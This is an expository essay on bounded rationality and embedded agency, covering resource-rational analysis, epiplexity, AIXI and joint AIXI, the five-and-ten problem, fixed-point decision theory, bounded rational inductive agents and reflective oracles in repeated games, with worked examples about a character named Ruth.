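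*Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have helped to develop, applies these ideas to human thinking. Researchers specify the problem a person faces, the mental procedures available and the time and effort each procedure takes. They work out which procedure best balances its benefits against that time and effort, and compare it with what people do.

Suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining possible outcomes and picking the option that comes out ahead in more of them. The evidence favours the better option 70% of the time, and whichever option it favours comes out ahead in 70% of the outcomes they imagine. They gain one point for a right choice and lose one for a wrong choice. On average, they gain 0.16 points per decision if they imagine one outcome, 0.23 if they imagine three and 0.27 if they imagine five.

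If imagining an outcome takes one second and acting takes another, imagining one outcome before acting is best, because it earns 0.08 points a second and imagining three earns 0.06. If acting takes ten seconds, imagining five outcomes is better than imagining one or three. In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that people may be right to base many decisions on very few samples.

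The main weakness of resource-rational analysis is that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing the right procedures and the right penalties for using time and other resources. The analysis explains more if researchers measure those penalties separately, or use them to predict behaviour in a new task.

All three approaches can express Ruth's choice between an estimate and a proof, but they need much more information than Solomonoff or Garrabrant induction does. They also do not replace a theory of logical uncertainty, because someone has to supply the 30% chance of an overrun and the 90% reliability of the estimate. A more recent theory, that of bounded rational inductive agents, applies a test like Garrabrant's to choices of action.

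### Information for observers with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) changes the definition of information instead of the definition of rationality. It observes that Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and it introduces *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Epiplexity excludes *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that looks random to that observer.

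Suppose a pseudorandom generator, which is a short program, turns a secret 100-bit number into a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The million bits have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program and the secret number describe them completely. M would therefore learn to predict them after a limited number of mistakes. But an observer with too little time to find the secret number would see noise with almost no structure to learn.

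The order of the data can also change how much surprise it contains for an observer with limited computing time. Suppose someone reveals two random 500-bit prime numbers and then their product. The primes contain nearly 1,000 bits of surprise, and the product adds none, because the observer can compute it by multiplying. If the product comes first, it contains nearly 1,000 bits, and the first prime adds almost 500 more for an observer who can't factor the product. The second prime adds nothing, because the observer can find it by division. An observer with unlimited time would count the same total in either order. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes the practical consequences of such effects for the order in which scientists run experiments and present training data to a learning system.

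*From Entropy to Epiplexity* concludes that computation can create information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) says instead that computation gives a learner more access to a fixed amount of information. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 shelf labels in Ruth's library is wrong. Finding it gives her 10 bits of information. If she has time to check only half the labels, she has an even chance of finding it, and otherwise narrows it down to the other 512, which gives her 1 bit. On average she gains 5.5 bits, and checking more labels would raise that to at most 10.

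The two papers measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. The labels always contain the same 10 bits, but how much of that information Ruth can use depends on how much checking she has done. A similar difference appears in quantum physics, where *Computational relative entropy* (2025) finds that an observer with limited computing power may be unable to compress quantum states that have almost no entropy for one with unlimited computing power.

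Complexity measures that limit computing time are more realistic than Kolmogorov complexity, but less general. Changing the universal machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant. Changing the time budget can matter far more, because a million bits that look like noise on a small budget can be recognized as the output of a short program on a larger one, so a time-limited measurement means little unless the budget is stated.

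Bauwens and Kuznetsov's classification bound combines the two approaches. As in Garrabrant induction, its time limit applies to the patterns, not to the predictor that learns them.

Epiplexity is also meant to measure what an observer can learn from data, without reference to any task. It could show that the supplier's invoice numbers contain a pattern that Ruth has time to learn, but not whether learning it would be a better use of her 20 minutes than working on the estimate.

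## Choosing actions from inside the world

Neither Solomonoff induction nor Garrabrant induction includes a rule for choosing actions. Finding one is hard because the rule has to compare what would follow from each option, even though an agent inside the world may already be able to predict which option it will take.

### AIXI and its boundary

AIXI dates from 2000, when Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, joined Solomonoff's predictor to decision theory. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation o and a numerical reward r. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, and shorter programs again have more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes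 the decision rule in one line. For an agent that lives for m cycles, the action in cycle k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) }

W is the total weight of the programs that print those observations and rewards when they read those actions, where each program has weight 2^(−length). W weights each future's total reward by how plausible that future is. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action at that point, given everything the agent would have seen by then. "Argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum.

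Suppose Ruth has two days to put up bookcases and hires one crew each morning. Her usual crew puts up 5 a day. A new crew puts up either 12 a day or none, and the program for "12 a day" is one bit longer, so 12 has probability 1/3 and none has probability 2/3. With only one day, she should hire the usual crew, because she would expect only 4 bookcases from the new one. With two days, under the formula, she should try the new crew first. She expects 4 bookcases on the first day and learns by evening how good the crew is. On the second day she keeps the new crew if it is good and otherwise goes back to her usual one, for an average of about 7.3 bookcases. Her expected total is 11.3, compared with 10 if she starts with the usual crew.

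AIXI's formula contains both options and a ranking of results, so it answers the objection from omission in its simplest form. Hutter reports that a computable approximation of AIXI learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

The formula also puts the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* calls such a player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on and made of the same material.

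The later max signs in the formula reflect this boundary's assumption that the agent will still choose the best action on every future day. Suppose Ruth is thinking of working through the night. An AIXI-style calculation could account for the world garbling her instructions the next day, but not for Ruth giving worse instructions because she is tired. Hutter asks whether AIXI has and uses a model of itself, and leaves the question open.

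A variant called Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions instead of assuming they will be the best, then looks for a better next action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that it still keeps two separate sets of beliefs. Its actions change only its beliefs about itself, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment.

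### Treating actions as data

A more direct way to remove the boundary is to write actions and percepts in one record and let Solomonoff's M predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI* and observe that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

In AIXI, only percepts change the weights of the hypotheses, whereas in joint AIXI actions change them too, because a hypothesis that predicted the agent's action gains weight. Ruth's records of second electricians illustrate the difference. Suppose she has not checked whether the work is behind schedule and thinks it is as likely to be behind as not.

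| | Work on schedule | Work behind |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Ruth hires | 10% | 90% |
| Late finish if she hires | 10% | 70% |
| Late finish if she does not | 20% | 80% |

Hiring the electrician cuts the risk of a late finish by 10 percentage points, whether or not the work is behind. A calculation like AIXI's treats those two cases as equally likely whatever Ruth does, so the risk is 40% if she hires him and 50% if she does not. Joint AIXI treats her choice as evidence about the schedule. If she hires him, the probability that the work is behind rises to 90%, and the risk of a late finish is 64%. If she does not, the probability falls to 10%, and the risk is 26%. Joint AIXI therefore recommends against hiring him, although he would help in either case. This is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken.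 The two calculations would agree if Ruth checked the schedule first.

Putting actions in the record can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. AIXI's mixture contains this environment with a fixed positive weight, so it gives any series of matching rewards, however long, at least some fixed positive probability.

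The joint model has no such floor. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that M can fail to predict a very simple pattern in part of a stream, and Wyeth and Hutter apply this to the copied digits. For some infinite series of actions, the model's forecast of the correct reward falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount infinitely often. If that amount is 0.1, for example, the probability of the whole series of rewards is at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × ..., which tends to zero, so the joint model does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

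Rescaling M's forecasts so that they add up to 1 fixes this. Suppose M gives 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.39 to programs that print nothing more. Dividing both forecasts by 0.61 raises the correct one to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this rescaling, the probability given to the correct next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment that keeps running, whatever the agent does. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they doubt that it extends to environments with randomness.

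The negative theorem concerns the worst possible series of actions, which Wyeth and Hutter call adversarial. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such actions. They study the worst case because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in M, so they have no useful guarantee about those actions. In the copying environment, an agent that wants reward should send 1 every time, and M easily learns an endless record of 1s. Joint AIXI would avoid the problem if it settled on that policy, but the theorems do not show that it would settle on it.

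Meulemans and colleagues prove a more positive result for agents with a joint model. They call a hypothesis about the agent and its environment together a *universe*. If the agent's mixture dominates the actual universe, including the agent's own way of choosing, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. M does not meet this condition for joint AIXI, but they construct mixtures that do. Some of these mixtures use reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can use the same device.

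The convergence applies to the history that actually occurs. To compare its options, the agent also needs forecasts for actions it never takes, and a forecast is undefined if the agent gives that action zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture gives positive probability to every action after every history. Adding one universe where everything happens at random satisfies this requirement.

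The forecasts may still be useless. Suppose every universe in Ruth's mixture except the random one rules out her hiring the electrician. Her forecast of what would happen if she hired him then depends only on the random universe, so it is no better than a coin toss, whatever she knows about electricians. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects turning right to be a disaster because it would do so only if it were broken. If it always turns left for this reason, its reasoning is faulty.

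### The five-and-ten problem

The same difficulty arises when an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Even if it uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payment given each action, and takes the action with the higher estimate, it can still take the $5 every time.

For example, suppose "the agent takes the $10" has a price of 0.1 cents, and "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" has a price of 0.01 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 10% chance of receiving the $10 if the agent takes it. If the alternative is receiving nothing, the expected payment is $1. The expected payment for taking the $5 is $5, so the agent takes the $5. Both statements are then false, so both prices were nearly right, although their ratio was badly wrong.

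A wealthy trader can keep the ratio wrong forever by betting that the agent will get nothing if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5 instead, the bet is cancelled and all stakes are returned. The agent then takes the $5, so the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet the next day. Some logical inductors contain such a trader, and an agent that relies on one of them ends up always taking the $5. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) notes that Garrabrant pointed out that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor fails for this kind of reason.

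This supports the objection from generality. One can also build a logical inductor that handles this problem correctly, by setting the price of every statement already proved to $1 and keeping each day's prices consistent with "and", "or" and "not". A short proof shows that taking the $10 pays $10, so the ratio is correct. The criterion allows both this inductor, whose agent takes the $10, and the earlier one, whose agent takes the $5. The repair also requires a proof, and Ruth has no proof of how a supplier she turned down would have performed.

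Even proofs can mislead an agent about its own options. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that searches for a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent with enough time to search always takes the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose the statement has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
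2. The first half of the statement is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any statement for which the axioms can prove this also has a proof.

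Thinking for longer does not help, because the proof is valid. The agent could consider any proof about payments, shortest first, which leads it to take the $10 in this simple world. But misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes more complicated, while useful ones do.

A common remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, where the agent takes any action whose predicted probability falls below some small number ε. The agent then sometimes takes the $10, and the trader that bet against it loses money. In the long run the agent takes the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

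Exploration can be dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous. It also shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that explores this way applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may see no point in punishing it, so exploration makes stealing look profitable. If the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

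### Supposing something impossible

An agent's program and inputs determine its action, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. If the program takes the $5, then "this program takes the $10 on these inputs" is false in the same way as "1 + 1 = 3". A question about what would follow if it were true is *counterpossible*. A logical inductor can answer such questions while it is uncertain which action the program will take. Once the deductive process refutes the statement, the probability the inductor assigns to it tends to zero, and the logical induction criterion no longer determines what would follow from it.

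Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, depends on counterpossible questions because the agent must consider what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option", which is possible because such agents could exist.

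This avoids the contradiction, but an agent that knows its own program would have to set that knowledge aside, and it is unclear what else the agent should set aside. Ruth can imagine being the kind of person who never hires a second electrician. But that person might also plan better or take on smaller jobs, and then imagining that person would not show Ruth what would happen if she turned the electrician away from this job.

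### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

*Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, does without a separate category of actions. An action is simply an event that happens because the agent believes it will. The agent has a rule b, which takes a set of probabilities p and returns the probabilities that events would have if the agent believed p. FixDT imposes two conditions:

- The agent's beliefs must satisfy b(p) = p, so that they are still correct once their own effects are taken into account.
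- Among the beliefs that satisfy this, the agent adopts those with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem ensures that at least one such p exists, just as it does for prices in Garrabrant's market.

Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning next month's race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. Suppose also that the probability that she trains always equals the probability she assigns to training. If that probability is t, her chance of winning is 0.04 + 0.32t, which is 12% when t is 0.25 and 28% when t is 0.75.

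Every value of t is self-fulfilling, so FixDT can pick any of them. If she cares only about winning, it picks t = 100%, which gives her a 36% chance of winning. If winning is worth $100 to her and the effort of training is as bad for her as losing $40, the expected value in dollars is 4 − 8t, so FixDT picks t = 0.

Active inference instead treats a goal as a belief that the agent holds with artificially high confidence. If the runner fixes her probability of winning at 28%, she can make her beliefs consistent by training with 75% probability. This improves on 25%, but there is no reason for her to stop at 75%. If she fixes it at 50%, the equation requires a 144% chance of training. She cannot make any goal above 36% consistent by acting, so she would have to distort another belief, such as how much training helps. (Belief webs, a more recent proposal, replace the fixed goal with a slight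 upward pull on the probability.)

FixDT can solve the five-and-ten problem if b is correct. It evaluates taking the $10 using beliefs in which the agent is certain to take it, so it never divides by zero. But the agent has to learn b. Let p be its probability of taking the $10, and suppose the true rule is b(p) = p. A false hypothesis says that the agent takes the $10 only half as often as it expects to, so b(p) = p/2. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight, its overall rule is b(p) = 0.75p, and the only fixed point is p = 0. It therefore expects to take the $5, and does. Both hypotheses predicted this perfectly, so the false one loses no weight and the agent never learns the true rule.

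Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. Suppose Ruth publishes the probability that enough volunteers will come on opening day. If she publishes 60%, the true probability becomes 65%, and if she publishes 40%, it becomes 35%. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are fixed points because publishing them makes them exactly right. If she keeps correcting her forecast to match the results, anything above 50% moves towards 100% and anything below moves towards 0%. Experience therefore favours hypotheses that push her forecast towards 0% or 100%, and an agent could learn those fixed points. It would struggle to learn the one at 50%, because small errors there grow. But the fixed points an agent can learn are not always good ones. If Ruth starts at 40%, her corrections will lead to an opening day without enough volunteers.

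### Testing what a hypothesis promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what an untaken action would have paid, because their theory defines rewards only for the options the agent takes. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one option from a finite list, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *bounded rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

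- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The agent can therefore keep rejecting a higher promise only if the hypothesis has a bad record.

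In the five-and-ten problem, let the $5 be a reward of 0.5 and the $10 a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 violates the coverage condition, because the hypothesis "take the $10, which pays 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in every round. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and every test yields the predicted reward. The agent can then reject it only finitely often, so its estimate must rise to 1. Since the agent cannot overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also approach 1, which means taking the $10 in nearly every round.

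The wealthy trader's trick does not work here, because a hypothesis that the $10 pays nothing can promise only 0 for taking it and so cannot stop the agent from testing a hypothesis that promises 1. The BRIA criterion is the kind of condition demanded in the objection from generality. It guarantees a feature of agency, since every agent that meets it learns to take the $10.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but cannot bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Suppose hypothesis A has a wealth of 1.5 and promises 0.9, but the action it chooses always yields 0.4. Hypothesis B promises 0.6, can afford to bid it, and always delivers it. A wins the first two rounds and loses 0.5 each time. It can then bid only 0.5, so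 B wins the third round.

Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so A can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimation does too.

This algorithm needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no BRIA can run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. Two more theorems describe what a BRIA earns:

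- If a fast program can identify an option in each round that guarantees at least some reward, the agent's long-run average is at least the average of those guarantees.
- If an option's rewards look random to any program with the agent's computing power, the agent's long-run average is at least that option's average reward. For example, suppose one option pays a remote binary digit of pi and the other pays a known amount. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, the agent learns to bet on the digit when the known amount is below 0.5, and to take the known amount when it is above 0.5.

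The first theorem also covers a problem where an agent that could predict itself perfectly would contradict itself. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would take the first option, it would prefer the second, and vice versa. A BRIA learns to take the sure 0.5 in nearly every round, because the other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

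The *folk theorem* is about two BRIAs playing a game. Suppose each can cooperate or defect. They get 0.7 each if both cooperate and 0.3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. The theorem shows that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their guarantee, some pair of BRIAs will come arbitrarily close to it in the long run. It also shows that no BRIA gets less than its guarantee.

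Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time. The criterion does not fix when they run their tests, so both may test defection in the same rounds. Each then gets 0.3, and the hypothesis that predicted a payoff of 1 for defecting loses credibility. But another pair could defect 99% of the time and cooperate in the remaining rounds, which gives each player an average of 0.304. The theory guarantees that a BRIA will take the $10, but it does not determine whether two BRIAs will cooperate.

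Unlike a logical inductor's probabilities, a BRIA's estimates need not become coherent in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure coherence. They suspect that a logical inductor with some pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA.

Unlike AIXI, a BRIA aims only for the reward in the current round. If Ruth spends Monday teaching a volunteer to catalogue books, the benefit comes in later rounds, so it doesn't count toward her reward for Monday.

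The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem. Testing hypotheses can also be dangerous. If a hypothesis promises Ruth a reward of 1 for skipping the electrical inspection, and keeps promising more than she expects from her other options, she has to test it by skipping the inspection. A resulting fire could destroy her only library, even though it would not change an average over infinitely many rounds.

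## Predicting other agents that are predicting you

Ruth and the joiner play matching pennies each evening to decide who sweeps up. Each secretly picks heads or tails, and they reveal their choices at the same time. Ruth wins if the coins match, and the joiner wins if they differ.

An observer who only watches could treat the joiner's choices as a data stream, because he would never react to the observer's forecasts. If a program generated the choices, M would learn to predict them. But Ruth acts on her forecasts, and the joiner sees the results. If she notices that he shows heads on even dates and starts to match him, he will notice that he is losing and change his habit. His choices then depend on what he thinks she expects, which depends on what she thinks he expects.

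Giving each of them the other's decision program would not help, because her program would run his, which would run hers, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man tries to guess which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by working out what the opponent expects him to think.

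The standard solution in game theory is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. If the joiner showed heads 60% of the time, Ruth could win 60% of the time by always showing heads. If he shows heads 50% of the time, she wins half the time whatever she does. She then has no reason to change, but no reason to randomise either. The equilibrium does not explain how two players who start out unsure of each other would come to play it.

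### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer modeled games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees what everyone does, updates a prior over the others' strategies, and chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. Crucially, each player's prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

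A prior like this dominates the true distribution of play, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the player's forecasts converge to the truth. Each player then responds optimally to a nearly correct forecast, so their play comes close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy.

The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their priors. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of strategies that meets it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives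 to these strategies, her best plan is to cooperate until a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever. That plan is also in the set. If we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best plan is no longer in the set.

Adding the missing plan does not solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If we add Ruth's best plan to the joiner's hypotheses, his forecasts change, and his new best plan may be missing from her hypotheses. Adding it changes her best plan, and so on. The set of strategies has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best plans of players whose hypotheses are drawn from it.

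Later theorems suggested that no large set could do this. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for games like matching pennies, no set of strategies meets all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a non-random one whose every move the random one would make with at least some minimum probability.
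- The set always contains a nearly best response.

Non-random strategies cause a problem in matching pennies. If Ruth and the joiner each learned to predict the other's moves with certainty, both would win every evening, which is impossible because each round has only one winner.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games in which a small random amount changes each payoff. A rational player randomises only when two options are exactly tied, and such ties have probability zero in these games. The players therefore never randomise, and almost surely fail to learn to predict each other.

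### Why AIXI's hypotheses exclude another AIXI

AIXI can represent a world containing a second AIXI only if one of the programs it uses as hypotheses reproduces the second AIXI's choices.

Suppose a program tries to do this by estimating the values of heads and tails ever more accurately. After a million steps its estimates might be 0.51 for heads and 0.50 for tails, but some short program that has not yet printed anything could still put tails ahead. Because the machines behind AIXI's hypotheses cannot erase their output, the imitator must either print a move that may turn out to be wrong or keep waiting, perhaps forever.

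AIXI is harder to compute than every environment it considers, so its prior gives no weight to a world with another AIXI in it. The convergence theorems therefore do not apply, and nothing guarantees that two AIXIs would learn to predict each other, though this does not prove that they would play badly.

Giving the hypotheses access to an *oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions no program can answer, usually recreates the problem at a higher level of computational power. An oracle for the halting problem, for example, makes the hypotheses more powerful, but it also makes an agent that combines them all harder to compute, so a gap remains between the agent and its hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same gap appears with any oracle whose answers are fixed.

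### An oracle for programs that consult it

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, close this gap by answering some questions at random. Each question is whether a program will print 1 on a given input with probability above some threshold, such as 80%. The program can toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

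The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 80%, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, since the program would never print 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always print 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes 20% of the time, the program prints 1 exactly 80% of the time, and at the threshold both answers are allowed.

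Some programs may run forever without printing anything. The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1, so every program yields a proper probability distribution. An agent that uses the oracle can then belong to its own class of hypotheses:

1. *Finding probabilities.* The agent asks whether a probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find it to within a thousandth.
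2. *Combining hypotheses.* The hypotheses are all the programs that can consult the oracle. One of these programs dominates all the others, as M dominates the computable predictors. It needs its own earlier forecasts, which it gets by asking the oracle about itself instead of running itself.
3. *Choosing an action.* Suppose the agent values heads at 0.7 and tails at 0.6. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2, or 0.55, and asks whether this is above 1/2. If the answer is yes, it chooses heads. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

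Calculating the two values ever more precisely would never prove them equal, but an agent with the oracle does not need to know whether they are. Its best strategy is therefore in the same class as the strategies it considers, and that class also includes every computable strategy. Researchers call the resulting agent *reflective AIXI*.

This class avoids Nachbar's result by breaking his third condition, because it contains a randomising strategy that no non-random strategy in the class can keep imitating. Foster and Young's result is compatible with that of Wyeth and colleagues, who consider only computable payoffs. Foster and Young's result holds for almost all payoffs, but a payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable, so the result need not hold for computable ones.

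### What the theorems guarantee about play

Suppose first that the players know the game and everyone's strategy. Every computable game then has strategies, computable with the oracle, that are best responses to one another.

Kalai and Lehrer's case is harder, because the players know the game but not each other's strategies. Leike and colleagues announced in 2016 that reflective oracles gave the required grain of truth, provided all the players knew the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof and showed that the players don't need to know the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer at random when heads and tails have equal value.

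If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. If Ruth is the first player, she wins two evenings out of three. She could win every evening by always showing heads, and the joiner could win every evening by showing the opposite of her pattern. But each is almost certain that any change would bring zero reward forever, so neither changes. They accurately forecast what actually happens, but they never see anything that would correct their beliefs about the changes they don't try.

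*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response tends to 1 in any computable game. They do not need to know at the start that other players exist. But the guarantee only covers how well they do from their current position, so an early experiment could still cause permanent damage.

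Kusum's more recent result applies even when Ruth has no accurate hypothesis about the joiner as a whole. Suppose that on Fridays he shows heads with a probability between 60% and 70%, while his other choices follow no computable pattern. A predictor based on a reflective oracle learns to keep its Friday forecasts within this range or arbitrarily close to it. If the Friday rule takes K bits to describe, the expected sum of the squared distances from these forecasts to the range is at most about 0.35 × (K + a constant), which is similar to the bound for Solomonoff induction.

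The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts, except that when a Friday forecast falls outside the range, the rival uses the nearest allowed value. The rival is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, because those hypotheses can query the predictor. Dominance therefore limits how much better the rival can do. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether the rescaled M can learn partial rules that involve chance. Kusum answers this question for the reflective version but not for M.

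### What the oracle leaves out

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could use it to compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior and then deterministically do the opposite, so the answer would be wrong. But Leike and colleagues found a program that approaches one such oracle. At stage k, it proposes answers to the first k questions, runs the programs they ask about for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it cannot extend its answers without a contradiction, it goes back and tries others. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when.

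Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an advantage over AIXI, which nobody has shown how to approximate as well. They also accept that reflective AIXI still models intelligence with unlimited computing power.

All the players must also use the same oracle, and more than one oracle may fit the definition. Suppose Ruth and the joiner have to carry shelves together. The front stairs take one hour and the back stairs take two, and if they go to different stairs, nothing gets carried. Each uses the front stairs if the oracle answers that the other will probably do so, and the back stairs otherwise. An oracle that answers yes to both questions is correct, because both people then use the front stairs, and an oracle that answers no to both is also correct, because both then use the back stairs. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since neither person could carry the shelves alone after switching stairs.

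If Ruth had the first oracle and the joiner had the second, they would go to different stairs. Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. Even then, the theory takes the oracle as given, and in this example the oracle determines whether the work takes one hour or two.

### One's own choice as evidence about others

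Meulemans and colleagues call their joint model *embedded universal predictive intelligence* when it has a Solomonoff-style prior. An agent that uses such a model can treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 extra point whatever the other does. But an agent that knows it is playing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 2 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

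In a repeated version, the players are copies but do not know this at the start. Each assigns some probability to playing a copy and the rest to playing someone whose strategy is drawn independently at random. They care only about the current round. Cooperating raises the chance that the other player cooperates by the probability that the other is a copy. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 points to a player and its own defection is worth 1, so it should cooperate when the probability of playing a copy is above 50%. The table shows what happens if this probability starts at 20%, with illustrative figures for the random strategies.

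| Rounds in which both have defected | Chance that a random strategy would have defected every time | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 20% | 56% | Cooperate |

The players cooperate from the fourth round on, and each further identical move makes them more confident that they are copies. If the chance in the second column never fell below 25%, the probability of a copy would never exceed 50%, and they would defect forever. So the same two agents can end up with either 2 points or 1 point a round, depending on their prior.

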